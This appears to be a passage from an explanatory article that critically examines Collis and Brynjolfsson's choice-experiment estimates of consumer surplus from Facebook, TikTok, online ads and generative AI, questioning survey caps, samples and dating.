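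Meta did more than provide access to its users. Liaqat, Kutzman and Garro designed the survey and analysed the data, and Liaqat wrote the paper with Collis. The team tried several valuation methods in pilots and chose the one that "worked best", without explaining what that meant. Meta benefits from evidence that people value its products, and outsiders cannot easily repeat a survey that runs inside Facebook, though none of this shows that the numbers are wrong.

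### Services people use but wish did not exist

A choice experiment asks what someone would accept to leave a service while everyone else stays. Part of the answer may be the cost of being left out, and that cost exists only because other people use the service. With *U* for how well off a person is, the two quantities are:

value in a choice experiment = *U*(I use it, others use it) − *U*(I don't, others do)

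value of the service existing = *U*(I use it, others use it) − *U*(nobody uses it)

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how much American college students valued TikTok and Instagram. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results for TikTok. Users valued four weeks of access at $55 on average, but would have paid $24 to have TikTok switched off for every user on campus, including themselves. The figure rose to $43 when the views of non-users were included. Results for Instagram were similar. Students most often gave the fear of missing out as their reason for using a platform they wished would disappear.

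The difference between the two formulas measures this fear. For the average user, being the only one without TikTok was $79 worse than being on a campus where no one had it.

This is a serious problem for Collis's social media figures, because all of them use the first formula. It also affects his model with Benzell, in which non-users are equally well off however many other people use Facebook. If non-users suffer when others join, shrinking the network has a benefit that the model omits, and its estimate of an 84.7 percent loss from a breakup is too high.

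It is unclear how far the result extends beyond students. Collis told Chui that older Americans valued Facebook more than younger ones because they had fewer other ways to keep up with grandchildren and other relatives. Older users may therefore have less reason to wish it gone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that effects on other people could make the true total differ from the sum of individual valuations, but they doubt this applies to search engines and maps. They seem right, since people don't need Google Maps just because their friends have it.

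### Addiction and happiness

Addiction is a separate objection, since a person can be hooked on an app that nobody else uses. Collis conceded to Chui that an app's consumer surplus might be "a big positive number" even if the app is bad for its users.

The 13-country paper offers some evidence that people's choices were mostly rational. Two years later, those who had deactivated Facebook for money were as likely to be using it as everyone else in the survey. The authors argue that more of them would have stayed away after a month's break if they had been acting against their own interests.

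But an addict would also go back to social media, and so would someone whose friends had never left. When the students in the earlier trial returned to their old habits, Collis and Eggers took this as a hint that curing addiction, "if it is indeed addiction", might take longer. The same behaviour cannot be evidence both for and against addiction. In the trial by Allcott and colleagues, people kept spending less time online after the month ended, which suggests that the break changed a habit for some of them.

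Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that GDP has the same fault, because it counts whatever people buy, wise or not. This is a weak defence, because the measure is meant to capture the well-being that GDP misses.

Collis also proposes measuring happiness directly, by asking people to rate it from one to ten. He told Chui that these ratings are subjective but "better than nothing", and he includes them in the dashboard he proposes on his Stanford Digital Economy Lab profile. The two kinds of measure can give very different impressions of the same service. Dutch students wanted a median of €97 to give up Facebook for a month, yet the students in the trial were no less satisfied with life when they had to cut back. Collis and Eggers leave it to future research to explain the difference.

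## Work at Carnegie Mellon on online advertising and generative AI

Collis joined Carnegie Mellon's Heinz College as an assistant professor in 2022 or 2023. He still used that title in slides that cite papers from 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now lists him as an associate professor, but the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy still lists him as an assistant professor.

The MIT profile also describes him as a current member of the Federal Economic Statistics Advisory Committee, but the US Department of Commerce closed that committee and 13 others on 28 February 2025, saying they had fulfilled their purposes. According to VOA, the US government broadcaster, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the decision and members learned of it by email.

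Collis also has a link to official statistics through the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence, a British research centre that counts GDP-B among its projects. The centre made the connection when it publicised *AI's overlooked $97 billion contribution to the economy*, an article that Collis and Brynjolfsson published in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2025.

### Do Facebook users mind the ads?

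An experiment that Facebook had been running since 2013 let Collis put a price on one drawback of the free service, its ads.

Facebook shows no newsfeed ads to 0.5 percent of its users. It assigns people to groups at random when they sign up, and they stay in the same group for as long as they have the account. Users in the ad-free group may still see a few ads elsewhere on the site.

*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) compares users who saw ads with users who did not, using the 13-country survey of spring 2022. The survey did not mention ads before offering people money to leave the platform, so it did not prompt them to complain about ads. *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, 2025) lists 39,647 participants who saw ads and 13,436 who did not.

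The median user without ads wanted $31.95 to leave for a month, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The 95 percent confidence interval runs from ad-free Facebook being worth $1.25 less to its being worth $3.06 more. (The authors print the interval with its signs reversed.)

Three dollars is small compared with $31, but it is fairer to compare it with what the ads earn. Facebook's monthly revenue per user was $5.12 in Europe and $16.10 in the United States and Canada. In most of the countries surveyed, the ads probably earn more than the dollar value of the typical user's annoyance.

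People who saw ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook, yet valued it about the same. This supports Collis's old objection to measuring value by time spent. Ads may send people to other websites, or replace posts that would have held their attention longer.

The result fits less well with Collis and Benzell's model, in which showing many more ads would roughly halve Facebook use. Both could be right if ads become a nuisance only at levels higher than the experiment tested.

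Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little sign that people who hate ads had quit Facebook before the survey, which would have hidden the harm from ads. The median user in each group had been on Facebook for more than 11 years, and the medians differed by only 11 days.

The survey may have missed people who value Facebook highly. According to the *Online Appendix for "The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads"*, the researchers first asked people whether they would leave Facebook for a month for money, and those who refused twice never saw an offer. Only 3.7 percent of users with ads and 4.7 percent of users without ads who saw the invitation answered the main question. The screening probably affects the $31 figure more than the comparison between users with and without ads, because both groups were screened.

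Nils Wernerfelt, a co-author who used to work at Meta, told Kellogg Insight that "all the regulatory brouhaha about this may be misplaced". The experiment can't support that claim, because much of the regulation concerns the personal data that companies use to target ads, and the researchers varied whether people saw ads, not what data Facebook used.

They also measured only harms that users notice. In their slides on the study, which the US Federal Trade Commission published, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that ads can steer people towards irrelevant or higher-priced products. Someone who overpays without realising it has no reason to value Facebook less. The study also compares individual users with and without ads while everything else stays the same. A ban on ads would also change which products people hear about, what those products cost and how Facebook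 makes money.

As with the rest of the 13-country research, Meta employees made up most of the team.

### From $97 billion to $183 billion

Collis next applied the choice experiment to generative AI, tools such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code on request. In their *Wall Street Journal* article, Collis and Brynjolfsson put Americans' consumer surplus from these tools in 2024 at $97 billion. The calculation takes one line:

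82.3 million users × $98 a month × 12 months = $97 billion

The number of users comes from a separate survey in late 2024, in which 40 percent of adults were regular users. The average user wanted $98 to give up AI for a month.

*What is Generative AI Worth?*, published by Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues in April 2026, describes the full method. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, to recruit people who had used generative AI. They asked each participant whether they would give up all such tools for a month, starting the next morning, for one randomly chosen sum: $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. After removing careless answers, they had 1,908 responses from March 2026, which they compared with 1,491 from July 2025.

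They then fitted a logit curve, as in the Facebook experiment, but this time also calculated the mean:

mean = area under the curve of people who refuse, from $0 to $500

The yearly totals are based on this mean, not on the median.

| Survey date given | Users | Mean per month | Median per month | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 (Collis's slides) | 82.3 million | $98 | just over $3 | $97 billion |
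| July 2025 (April 2026 paper) | 98.8 million | $98 | $3.39 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 (April 2026 paper) | 115.3 million | $124.50 | $11.48 | $172 billion |

The first two rows almost certainly describe the same survey. They have the same mean and nearly the same median, and the totals differ only because the earlier calculation assumes that 40 percent of adults use AI and the later one assumes 48 percent.

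The sources give different dates for the survey. Collis's undated slides, *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, date it to the end of 2024, with 2,000 people. The April 2026 paper dates the $98 figure to July 2025 and reports a median of $0.52 from a separate sample of 502 people in late 2024. If the paper is right, the $97 billion figure for 2024 combines 2024 users with 2025 valuations, and the true figure was probably lower.

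The latest estimate is $183 billion for July 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the results. That is 58 percent more than a year earlier. The growth since March came from new users, while the average valuation fell slightly. Casual users among the new ones may have lowered the average, but a slight fall between two surveys of about 2,000 people could also be noise.

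### How much of the growth is real

The lab attributes about $31 billion of the $56 billion rise between July 2025 and March 2026 to higher valuations among the original number of users. It attributes another $19 billion to new users at the old valuation, and $5 billion to the combination of the two.

The first part is doubtful because the two surveys seem to have used different top offers. The slides show the share of users who would keep AI when offered each sum, from 55.9 percent at $1 to 12.2 percent at $400, the highest offer listed. Joining those points with straight lines and measuring the area underneath, up to $400, gives $98.06. The $98 estimate therefore probably covers offers only up to $400, while the $124.50 estimate for 2026 covers offers up to $500.

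About 12 percent of users in the earlier survey had turned down $400, so extending it to $500 would add at most $12 to the 2025 mean. With the full $12 added, the mean would be about $110, and the increase per user would be 13 percent instead of the reported 27 percent.

The number of users in 2025 also looks too low, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues combine the valuation from July 2025 with the 48 percent of adults who used AI in February. Their chart shows 52 percent in May and 55 percent in August. With both corrections, total surplus grew by roughly 15 to 22 percent by March 2026, rather than almost 50 percent.

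The paper also has smaller errors. The median for 2025 appears as both $3.39 and $2.27, so the rise to 2026 is either a little over threefold or fivefold. The authors report 21 percent growth in users, but their figures imply 17 percent.

### A mean that depends on a few users

The mean of $124.50 is far above the median of $11.48 because a minority of users account for much of the total. In the slides, half of the $98 estimate comes from the range between $150 and $400, amounts that no more than 28 percent of users turned down. Collis lists no offers between those two amounts, so that half depends on how one interpolates between them.

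The cap affects the mean even more. In the curve that fits the 2026 mean and median, the share of people who refuse falls so slowly as offers rise that the mean would be infinite without a cap. Raising the cap from $500 to $1,000 would increase the mean to about $200.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their cap conservative, because 12 percent of people turned down $500 and some would want far more. But the fitted curve implies about 17 percent would refuse $500, so it overstates demand at the top of the range. They publish no confidence interval for the mean.

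The median avoids these problems and is lower. Half of American users would give up every AI tool for a month in exchange for less than the price of a cheap lunch. But the median rose at least threefold between the two surveys, which is better evidence of growing value than the change in the mean.

### Hypothetical offers and an unusual sample

Nobody in the AI surveys received money or lost access to anything, although Collis's slides present real stakes as part of his approach. An economics blogger assumed in *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) that the AI survey had probably used real stakes too.

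People asked for about 3.5 times as much money to leave Facebook when the offer was real as when it was hypothetical, but the same may not be true of AI. Some people may not have taken the AI question seriously, since 44 percent of users said they would give up AI for a month for $1.

A real version would be hard to run, because researchers can't easily check whether someone has stopped using AI, which is now built into search engines and office software.

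The sample matches the US population by age, gender and ethnicity, but not necessarily in how much people use AI. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses card payments by 174 million people to show that 2.9 percent of American consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026. In the March survey, 25.5 percent of respondents had a paid subscription.

The survey covers only AI users and includes subscriptions that employers pay for, while the card data cover all consumers and leave out business accounts. But if 56 percent of adults use AI, 2.9 percent of consumers is still only about 5 percent of users. Employer-paid subscriptions could explain the rest of the gap only if they made up most of the subscriptions in the survey. It is more likely that people who are paid to answer online surveys also use AI more than others do.

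That would inflate the total, because frequency of use is the best predictor of how much people value AI. Regular users' median valuation was about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users, after adjusting for other differences. Men valued AI about $9 more than women, and people who used it for work valued it about $9 more than those who did not. Older people also valued it more, although Egan and colleagues found that people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay for it.

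### What the total leaves out

Almost half of the respondents use AI in their jobs, so adding the full surplus to GDP would count some output twice, as with search engines. Using AI at work also raises the problem that Bursztyn and colleagues found with TikTok. An employee may want a large sum to give up AI mainly because colleagues would keep using it, and that part of the value would disappear if everyone stopped. The survey cannot separate that part from the rest.

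Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out wider effects, including addiction, the loss or gain of expertise, and changes in the pace of scientific discovery, so the true figure could be higher or lower. They also suggest that losing AI for a year might harm people more than losing it for twelve separate months, although their early surveys on other digital goods indicated the opposite.

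The blogger also objects that GDP-B counts the benefits of only some goods. When a person asks ChatGPT a question instead of searching the web, the surplus from AI rises while the surplus from search may fall. Counting only the surplus from AI would then overstate how much better off people are.

### Who gets the gains

In an extract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, Collis and Brynjolfsson compare the $97 billion with roughly $7 billion in US revenue from the generative AI products of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. In his slides, Collis concludes that consumers received about 93 percent of the gains, which is $97 billion divided by the sum of the two figures. This calculation counts all revenue as a gain to the companies, although they have large costs, so if anything it understates the consumers' share.

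For 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use $14.2 billion, which they describe as worldwide consumer revenue and treat as an upper limit for the United States. But the number is a July 2025 forecast by the research firm Gartner of worldwide spending on generative AI models in 2025. It can't serve as an upper limit for 2026, because AI companies have grown "extremely fast", according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026).

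Total revenue is the wrong comparison because much of it comes from businesses. According to estimates cited by Egan and colleagues, consumer subscriptions made up about 75 percent of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60 percent in early 2026. Consumers account for about 20 percent of Anthropic's revenue.

The card data allow a better check. If 2.9 percent of the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 pay for AI, that is about 6 million people. Nearly all of them have plans that cost $30 a month or less, so they spend around $2 billion a year, or somewhat more since some pay for several services.

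If every user valued AI at only the median of $11.48 a month, the total would still be about $16 billion a year, several times what consumers pay. Collis's claim that consumers receive much more than they pay for therefore holds up well, even if the $172 billion figure is inaccurate.

Egan and colleagues expect this to last unless one company's models pull clearly ahead. They found that customers are sensitive to price and see the services as increasingly similar. Only 20 to 45 percent of subscribers to the main services stay for a year. The survey results are consistent with this, as people who used ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI.

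The economist Paul Krugman argued in autumn 2026 that hardly any of AI's benefits reach ordinary Americans. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, replied that Krugman had ignored the benefits to consumers, among others. Collis's results offer some support for both views. The total gain is large, but 44 percent of adults did not use AI in late 2025, and half of those who did valued it at less than $12 a month.

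### Why productivity figures lag behind

Collis does not expect official statistics to show these benefits soon. In his slides, he writes that AI's productivity gains are "yet to be seen" and lists forecasts that differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add at most 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth, Tyler Cowen expects 0.5, and Goldman Sachs expects 1.5.

He gives two reasons why people could adopt AI so quickly with so little effect on productivity. One is the "productivity J-curve", an idea from Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Companies that adopt a major new technology first spend time and money on training staff and reorganising work. Statisticians count those costs but not most of what the training and reorganisation create, so measured productivity can dip before it rises.

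The other reason is that GDP and productivity measure production, so they would leave out much of the benefit of a free chatbot even after companies had adapted and the delayed gains expected under the J-curve had appeared.

Evidence from 2026 is consistent with a delay. Carollo and colleagues judged that AI's effects on productivity were still small and that the recent improvement probably had older causes. In November, Furman wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that he believed AI was starting to raise productivity slightly, but that the signs were debatable. So far, AI has affected GDP more clearly through spending. Furman estimates that building data centres and the related rise in share prices have together raised GDP by about 0.6 percent.

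Brynjolfsson is more optimistic than the Federal Reserve staff. In a *Financial Times* article quoted in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, he wrote that US data for 2025 suggested a "harvest phase" in which earlier investment begins to produce results. Rock, his co-author on the J-curve, also expects strong productivity growth, but attributes the growth so far to the machine learning of the 2010s. He thinks generative AI is too new to show up in the data.
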